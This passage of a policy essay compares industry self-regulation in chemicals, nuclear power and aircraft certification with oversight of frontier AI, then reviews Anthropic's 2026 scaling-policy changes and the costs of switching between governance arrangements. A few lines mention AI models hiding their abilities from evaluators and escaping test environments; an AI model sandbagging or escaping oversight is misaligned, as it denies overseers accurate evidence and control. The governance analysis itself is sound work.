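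The evidence that members improved more slowly is weak, because the difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies. Members may also have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully. And emissions data are of little use for judging whether the codes prevented another Bhopal. Still, the study gives good reason to doubt that the programme made members clean up faster.

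By 2002, the industry had replaced Responsible Care's old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that a federal report credited this research with directly helping to improve Responsible Care. King argues that effective programmes rely on impartial checks and either a threat of regulation or pressure from campaign groups.

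### Nuclear plants that inspect one another

American nuclear companies also had a shared reputation to protect after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year. A serious accident at the worst plant could have turned the public against all of them, which is why Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about the institute *Hostages of Each Other*. He judged the companies' self-regulation a surprising success.

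INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) describes inspections in which a team of 15 to 20 people visits each plant about every two years. Some are permanent staff. Others are engineers from rival companies' plants, who run similar reactors and so know where a plant is likely to cut corners. The team watches operators handle simulated emergencies, examines equipment and maintenance, and assesses whether managers take safety seriously.

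The team rates the plant from 1 (excellent) to 5 (safety margin substantially reduced) and reports the rating only to the company's chief executive. At a closed meeting each year, chief executives see the plants ranked from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the transformation of commercial nuclear power*. An executive at the power company NRG Energy told Claims Journal (2010) that chief executives are "really challenged by their peers" over their results and their plans to improve.

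If a company won't fix a serious problem, INPO can take it up with the chief executive, then the board of directors, and finally suspend the company's membership. By 2007 it had never needed to suspend a member. A suspended company would struggle to buy insurance, because the industry's mutual insurer reads INPO's inspection reports.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government agency that licenses reactors, can go further and close a plant. King and Lenox, drawing partly on Rees, report that INPO twice showed the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown after its own inspection. Rees called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The chemical industry's association had no comparable regulator backing its codes.

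In the early 1980s, a typical American nuclear plant produced 63% of its maximum possible power and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007, the median plant produced more than 91%, and most plants had no such shutdowns. Workers' accident rates and total radiation exposure had both fallen by a factor of seven.

INPO published these figures itself, and they don't show how much of the improvement it caused. The NRC was supervising the same plants, and companies also had a financial reason to fix faulty equipment, since they earn more when their reactors run without interruption. The system also failed to prevent serious damage to the reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002, INPO warned the whole industry about the damage, which it blamed partly on a poor safety culture.

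Critics thought the government had relied on INPO too much. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the watchdog group POGO, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". Private inspectors can save a regulator a lot of work, but a regulator that stops doing its own inspections may be unable to tell when the private ones have become too lenient.

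### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that a new aircraft design is safe before airlines in the United States can fly it. It has long let manufacturers' employees do some of this work on its behalf. Under a system that Boeing joined in 2009, the company chose, paid and managed these employees. Roughly 1,500 people worked in Boeing's certification unit, and an FAA office with a few dozen staff oversaw them.

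Two of Boeing's new 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had designed the software to act on a single sensor and had persuaded the FAA to let the company omit MCAS from the pilots' manual.

Boeing had also made the software more powerful during development. MCAS could originally move part of the tail by 0.6 degrees, but the final version could move it by up to 2.5 degrees and also worked at low speed. Some FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training did not, so they were judging an earlier, less dangerous version.

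Boeing had early evidence of the danger. According to the final report of the US House transportation committee, published in September 2020, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a 2012 simulator test. The pilot found the result catastrophic. Several Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA's interests knew about this test, and none of them told the agency.

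They had good reason to worry about their careers. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the delegated employees who replied reported undue pressure, and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing also had a strong financial reason to avoid extra scrutiny, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per aircraft if the MAX's pilots needed simulator training.

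Delegation sometimes works. U.S. airlines had almost no passenger deaths in the nine years before the first crash, and manufacturers' employees had helped certify most of their aircraft. But the FAA had come to depend on these employees to check the design and to tell it what had changed, and it had too few people of its own to notice when they kept quiet.

Congress changed the system in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each person Boeing selects and give them an adviser they can contact directly. Managers who interfere with the work expose the company to fines. Boeing must also disclose changes to safety-critical systems, and the FAA must review the assumptions behind unusual new features before it delegates work on them.

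The FAA took back the final safety approval of each new MAX before delivery and did not return part of that task to Boeing until September 2025. An expert panel requested by Congress reported in February 2024 that some Boeing employees still hesitated to raise safety concerns for fear of retaliation. Although the law had changed who appointed these employees, Boeing still controlled their pay and promotion.

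### What each arrangement saved

| Arrangement | What it saved | What rose |
|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's old audits | Operating cost: cheap audits for factories, and fewer measurements for the state to take itself | Monitoring cost: the board couldn't trust what auditors reported |
| Gujarat's reformed audits | Monitoring cost: readings the board could act on | Operating cost: higher fees, repeat measurements and pollution equipment, about $1,300 per factory in all |
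| Responsible Care | Operating cost: no inspectors and little public spending | Monitoring cost: outsiders had to work out from emissions records who had improved |
| INPO | Monitoring cost for the NRC and insurers, who could draw on expert inspections | Operating cost: $81.6 million in 2007, plus more than 600 people on loan during 2006 |
| Delegation to Boeing | Operating cost: a share of the 10,000 extra staff and $1.8 billion a year that the FAA said it would need to take back delegated work from the whole industry | Monitoring cost, then switching cost: the MAX stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months |

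The clearest comparison is between the two Gujarat systems. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that, for each factory, the reform cost $1,300 and produced $7,300 of benefits, mainly from cleaner air and water. INPO's budget came to about $800,000 per reactor, less than a plant can lose in a few days of unplanned shutdown.

Even if the FAA had to delegate, as its estimate suggests, it could have overseen Boeing's delegates more closely instead of leaving them largely alone. If it had hired another 100 engineers to oversee them, at $200,000 each, it would have spent $20 million a year, about 1% of the $1.8 billion that delegation was saving it across the industry. Delegation can be good value if the regulator spends some of the savings on checking the delegates.

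### Do the lessons hold for frontier AI?

The lesson about public authority applies most directly. Gujarat's board could cut off a factory's electricity, and the NRC could close a reactor. Responsible Care was not backed by any comparable threat, and its members improved no faster than other companies. Hadfield and Freedman describe a similar pattern in finance, where FINRA, a private body, regulates thousands of American brokerage firms under the supervision of a government agency.

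The official commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill similarly concluded in *Changing Business as Usual* (2011) that the offshore drilling industry would not reduce its risks enough without government oversight, but that oversight alone could not reduce them as far as possible. The Boeing case shows why a regulator also needs people who can understand what a company tells it and notice what is missing.

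AI's harms are harder to measure than smoke. In Gujarat, a second engineer could measure the smoke from the same chimney with the same kind of instrument. A second evaluator could similarly repeat a test on a saved copy of an AI model and count how often its safeguards failed. But repeating the test wouldn't settle whether the model was hiding its abilities, since two honest evaluators could draw different conclusions from the same evidence.

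There are also far fewer AI companies than factories, so random rechecks could miss every audit in a year. If six companies each had one audit a year and the state rechecked each audit with a probability of 20%, there would be a 26% chance that it rechecked none. But with so few audits, the state could recheck them all. Assigning auditors and paying them from a common fund would be as feasible for six companies as for 473 factories, provided that there were enough qualified auditors.

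A regulator must also choose carefully what it counts. BP reported that its injuries and spills had fallen by about 75% since 1999. Yet an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, and 11 more died on the Deepwater Horizon, which was drilling a well BP operated. Investigators of the refinery explosion found that BP had concentrated on ordinary workplace accidents and neglected the equipment and procedures that prevent explosions. An AI company could report fewer wrong answers and customer complaints each year while its models became more likely to help someone make a weapon. Counting escapes from test environments would be a better, though still incomplete, measure of that kind of danger than counting complaints.

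AI also changes much faster than reactors do. A visit every two years suits a plant that runs for decades, but an AI company may release several major models between visits. INPO's inspectors could also draw on long experience of what a good plant looks like, and nobody has that experience with highly capable AI. Inspectors at an AI company would still recognise basic failures, such as a dangerous test that nobody was monitoring.

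Boeing's MAX took years to develop, and one change during that time was enough to leave key officials with a mistaken understanding of the plane. AI companies can retrain a model or give it new tools within weeks, which makes the Boeing case more relevant. An approval should therefore apply only to the version that the evaluators tested, and a company should have to report any major change before relying on it.

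Secrecy is the greatest obstacle to copying INPO. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* reports that American reactors stood at only 66 sites and belonged to 26 companies, which made mutual inspection easier than it would be in the oil industry. According to King and Lenox, Rees noted that regulation had also limited competition between nuclear companies. Frontier AI has even fewer companies, but they compete much harder, and an OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic could learn methods worth billions of dollars.

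Bitter rivals have nevertheless accepted inspection when the danger was great enough. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other inspect their missile sites. AI companies could fund a permanent inspection staff and bar its members from working for a rival for several years after they leave. This would cost more than borrowing engineers and might attract fewer good inspectors. INPO's private ratings would be easier to copy, because a chief executive can learn that the company ranks last without seeing how any rival trains its models.

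It is less clear that AI companies see themselves as hostages of each other. A scandal at one may send customers to another, which rarely happened to nuclear companies because they had their own local markets. But the Hugging Face break-in also brought Anthropic new questions from regulators, even though OpenAI's models were responsible. The more governments respond to one company's failure by restricting all of them, the more reason each has to care how the others behave.

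The most important difference is the size of the possible harm. After Bhopal and the MAX crashes, governments and companies could still study what had gone wrong and change the rules. They may not be able to do so after an engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of control over AI. The regulator therefore needs the power to act before the first disaster, on evidence that would seem weak in an industry with a long accident record.

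Three Mile Island offers some hope, because the nuclear industry created INPO within a year even though the accident killed nobody outright. The Hugging Face break-in was a similar warning, but the White House accord that followed has no penalties. In that respect, it is closer to Responsible Care than to INPO.

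## How hard is it to change from one arrangement to another?

The nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) within a year of the Three Mile Island accident, but Congress took 21 months after the second Boeing 737 MAX crash to change how the FAA used Boeing's employees in certifying aircraft. Changing arrangements involves building new expertise, transferring existing knowledge, renegotiating terms, accepting weaker protection during the transition, and overcoming resistance from those who benefit from the old arrangement.

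### The parts of a switching cost

| Part | Moving to an internal team | Moving to a contract | Moving to regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New expertise | Retrain engineers who already know the models | Find one of a few competent evaluators | Recruit public staff, often for less than companies pay |
| Transfer of knowledge | Small, because records and colleagues stay in the company | Weeks or months of learning one company's systems | Companies must write down what their staff know in a form outsiders can check |
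| Renegotiation | Approval by management and the board | Agreement on access, fees and publication | Legislation, detailed rules and sometimes lawsuits |
| Interval without protection | Days to months | Weeks to months | Often more than a year |
| Resistance | Teams that lose staff or computing power | Executives who lose control over information | Companies and politicians who prefer the old rules |

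Expertise moves fastest inside a company, which can reassign engineers it already employs, whereas a government has no such pool to draw on. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in 2026 Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff from building models to alignment, security and monitoring, and that by the end of November it was moving more than 100 others.

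Expertise takes much longer to build when nobody has it yet. *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten, 2026) compares AI with nuclear strategy, where researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, and elsewhere took about 15 years to work out basic ideas such as deterrence. A testing agency could probably build expertise faster than that, since Britain's AI Security Institute has already tested dozens of models.

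Good records make knowledge easier to transfer. Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to record who supplied the evidence for each important decision, who challenged it, who made it, whether anyone could still undo it, and what happened afterwards. They also want every AI agent to have a named owner, a stated purpose and an expiry date, because an agent can keep running after the person who set it up has moved on. They propose this to make people accountable, but a new evaluator or regulator could also use the records to take over with less help from the company's staff.

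Running the old and new arrangements side by side can prevent a gap in protection. In the earlier worked example, six months of weaker protection during a move from a contract to regulation added $375 million of expected harm. Keeping the contract going for those six months would cost $95 million.

### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

A company can change its own rules without outside approval. This makes an internal arrangement quick to adapt but hard for others to rely on, as Anthropic's promise to pause showed.

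In September 2023, Anthropic became the first company to publish a safety framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy defined levels of dangerous ability, and Anthropic promised to stop training or hold back a model if the safeguards for the next level weren't ready. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic could at first relax its rules only in an extreme emergency, but a later version let it do so if a rival was about to reach the same level without equivalent safeguards.

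On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept its existing protections against helping people make chemical and biological weapons, but it moved strong protection against theft by governments to the industry list, which it doesn't promise to follow alone.

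Anthropic partly replaced the promise with two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals that the company describes as ambitious but not binding. In Risk Reports, published every three to six months, the company explains how dangerous it thinks its models are and why it is going ahead. An outsider must review a report only if it covers a model that could greatly speed up research and its public version omits important information.

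Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses the lead. If all its rivals with such models have strong safeguards, it will wait until its own are as good. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards and could lower them if rivals did less, whereas it now starts with weaker ones and raises them if rivals do more or if it is clearly ahead.

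### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument was that if it paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic had also struggled to tell when a model had crossed one of its risk thresholds. Anthropic (2026) said its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but even a long laboratory trial didn't establish that the risk was high. Some later safeguards looked impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called protection against the most capable government hackers "currently not possible".

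Holden Karnofsky, who led the change at Anthropic, adds in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the promise was distorting the company's judgement. If staff declared that a model had crossed a threshold, Anthropic might have to pause, so they felt enormous pressure to find that it hadn't. Karnofsky doesn't think they made unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

Even this change, which no outsider could block, took a year from when Karnofsky began pushing for it in February 2025. Later revisions came much faster. The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists four new versions between 2 April and 8 July, though some may have made only small changes.

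### What the critics say

Many people had understood the promise as binding. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote in a comment on the forum's copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast. The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him up so that he couldn't give in to temptation later. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic once told a sceptic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear". Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for this impression.

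Habryka and Mowshowitz object that Anthropic won acceptance from people worried about AI by pointing to its promise and then broke it. They don't argue that the company should have kept an unworkable rule. Mowshowitz expects the broken promise to make future agreements harder, between companies and with governments.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. They prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company wouldn't keep. But they worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without adding anything like the Risk Reports. They also doubt that a company would cause as much alarm by reporting high risk as by breaking a promise to pause.

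Chris Painter, METR's policy director, read an early draft and told TIME that Anthropic believed it had to shift into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk weren't keeping up with AI, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026).

### What Anthropic did next

Anthropic has since met at least one of its new goals. It had planned to build, by January 2027, an in-house method for finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to work at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders the company offers rewards for finding such weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it finished in October, almost three months early. That supports Karnofsky's view that achievable public goals get work done, although Anthropic assessed its own result.

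On 30 November, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its safety work by January. It also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

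Anthropic's shares rose almost 16% that day. Investors evidently didn't punish the company for the delay, though there were also rumours that it had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Mowshowitz had promised in the spring to admit he was wrong if Anthropic took a long and costly pause. This pause may well be costly, but it has been short so far, and Anthropic alone decides when it ends.

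### When a binding promise is better

Karnofsky and the critics disagree about whether a company should bind itself to a rule before it knows what the future will look like. Suppose, for illustration, that a company can promise today to pause when its models reach a certain ability. Pausing would prevent $10 billion of expected harm if it turns out to be right, but would cost society $4 billion if it turns out to be wrong.

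Without a promise, the company never pauses wrongly, but it may not always pause when it should, because a pause reduces its sales. The table gives the average benefit to society in billions of dollars.

| Chance that pausing will be right | Binding promise | No promise, and the company pauses 20% of the times it should | No promise, and the company pauses 80% of the times it should |
|---|---|---|---|
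| 20% | −1.2 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 3.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 80% | 7.2 | 1.6 | 6.4 |

A binding promise is better if the chance that pausing will be right is above one third for the less reliable company, or above two thirds for the more reliable one. So people who agree about how hard it is to predict AI can still disagree about binding promises because they trust the company to different degrees.

A company can also make its rules slow to change without making them permanent. Anthropic's board must approve any change to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but the company may publish the new version on the day it takes effect. Requiring 90 days' notice would prevent the company from quietly dropping a good rule just before a launch, while still letting it correct bad ones.

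### Contracts that end

A contract binds both sides only while it lasts. In insurance, this means protection can change quickly across a whole market. According to AI Central, insurers' new AI exclusions take effect when a policy is renewed, without a new law or court ruling. Many customers will find them only in the fine print. If yearly policies renew evenly through the year, half of an insurer's customers could have the new terms within six months and all of them within twelve.

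An evaluator's contract can end quietly, and confidentiality duties may stop the evaluator from telling its successor what it learned. Rosenbacke and colleagues would judge an evaluator's independence by asking "who can fire the supervisor, and who pays the pension". A better contract would require notice, a public reason for ending the work, and a handover of records to the next evaluator.

Withdrawal is harder to prepare for than non-renewal because it can come at any time. The Pentagon's three-day ultimatum to Anthropic, for example, left no time for a gradual handover, which would have harmed both sides much less than the ban and the lawsuits that followed.

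### Public bodies and public laws

Public arrangements can be easy to change. The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, within the government's standards agency, to test advanced models and develop safety guidance. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. That June, the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it a new mission, with more emphasis on national security, American competitiveness and opposing foreign rules that the administration considered burdensome. The administration could change the institute without a vote in Congress because no law had established it.

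Wallsten describes the institute as "dismantled and repurposed" in less than two years. "Dismantled" is too strong, since CAISI has continued to test models. But anyone who had relied on the institute's original safety mission had no way to make the government keep it.

Wallsten would protect research on AI governance from such changes by giving an independent institution a permanent endowment and basing it away from political capitals. The institution would have about 14 resident scholars and cost about $12 million a year. This independence would suit a research institute, but a body with the power to stop a model should answer to elected officials, even though they may change its priorities.

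Governments can also postpone laws they have already passed. The EU's rules for high-risk AI products were due to apply from August 2026. In the spring, AI Central reported that negotiators might delay them until December 2027. With that delay, companies that had prepared on time would have spent money 16 months earlier than necessary, and companies that had waited would benefit. If governments often postpone rules, companies will learn to put off preparing for them.

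The EU didn't postpone its duties for the most capable general-purpose models, but companies faced no fines for breaking them during the first year.

In Illinois, compulsory audits also start long after the law was signed, with nearly 18 months between the governor signing it in July 2026 and the first audits in January 2028. Auditors need some of that time to hire specialists, and companies need some to organise their records. But Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, and at that pace it would finish more than a dozen before the audits begin.

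Some protection will start earlier, since companies must report serious incidents from January 2027. Other legislatures could also start with the duties that need little preparation.

### Publication, then a contract, then a law

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose starting with publication because a company can do it alone, as early as next week. It would publish, for example, how long each new generation of models took to build and to check. The contract that lets an outsider halt some actions would come next, and a law would then make the arrangement durable.

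Rosenbacke and colleagues find a precedent in banking. Before the United States had a central bank, New York's banks ran a clearing house that examined its members when rumours spread, published what it found, and suspended or expelled those that failed. Government supervision came later. The researchers also studied 50 older safeguards and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. But they chose the 50 themselves, and rules that spread are easier to find than rules that people tried and forgot.

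Frontier AI provides some evidence for this order. Within months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar ones. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have done so, and write that these policies became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. Karnofsky explains that lawmakers worry about slowing the industry down, so they find it much easier to require what companies already do.

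This also limits what voluntary steps can achieve. American lawmakers copied the published framework but not the promise to pause. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic's change might lead regulators to dismiss companies' safety recommendations as insincere, or to conclude that companies can't keep the risk low without regulation.

Early steps might also weaken the demand for a law. In The Dispatch, Leicht points out that governments seriously re-examined private credit ratings only after the 2008 crisis. Wallsten cites work by Steven Callander that describes regulation as a race between policymakers, who need time to learn about a new industry, and the industry, which uses that time to gain political power.

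The record so far doesn't settle how hard it is to change from one arrangement to another. Companies' voluntary frameworks didn't stop Illinois lawmakers from passing their bill almost unanimously in May. Anthropic's demands for regulation have also grown. In June, four months after dropping its own promise to pause, the company asked in *Policy on the AI Exponential* for the government to be able to block dangerous releases. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presents the company's latest voluntary measures as first steps towards following the law he proposes.

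Some campaigners want both a voluntary agreement and government action. A letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) urges AI companies to agree at once on a way to slow down that outsiders can verify. The letter says this should not replace government action, which its writers expect to be too slow. The White House, though, chose a voluntary accord while the FRONTIER Act stayed in Congress. Nobody can tell whether Congress would have moved faster without the accord.

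There is fairly good evidence that voluntary practice helps lawmakers write disclosure rules, but much less that it leads to a legal power to stop a model. The EU gave the Commission that power although no AI company had first granted it to an outsider by contract, so lawmakers don't have to wait for a voluntary version. They can also pass a law early and let it take effect later, as Illinois did. Companies and auditors then have time to learn, but they know when the voluntary period ends.

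### When waiting is worth it

Waiting has value when people are likely to learn something that would change their decision. Suppose a testing rule costs $200 million to introduce and has an even chance of proving unsuitable, in which case a replacement costs another $200 million. Waiting a year to find the right design saves $100 million on average. But if the possible harm is $50 billion, the saving would be cancelled if the risk rose by 0.2 percentage points over that year.

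Fast technical change is a reason to wait before setting the details of a rule. Wallsten warns that a premature rule can push research in an unproductive direction that is hard to reverse once companies have invested in it. But waiting for certainty could mean waiting indefinitely, because evidence also goes out of date. Anthropic found that more powerful models were available by the time its biological studies finished.

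Being able to undo a mistake matters even more, because a company can resume a paused training run but can't recall a model that people have downloaded. It therefore makes sense to create a power to pause before anyone knows exactly when to use it, and to specify the tests in rules that an agency can revise quickly.

Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest how a company could decide when to go ahead with its next generation of models. Before it starts checking the current generation, it would publish a list of what that review must complete first. The list might include certain tests and an investigation of every serious incident. If building kept getting faster and checking didn't, the unfinished reviews would hold up the next training run, and the company would have a strong reason to spend more on checking.
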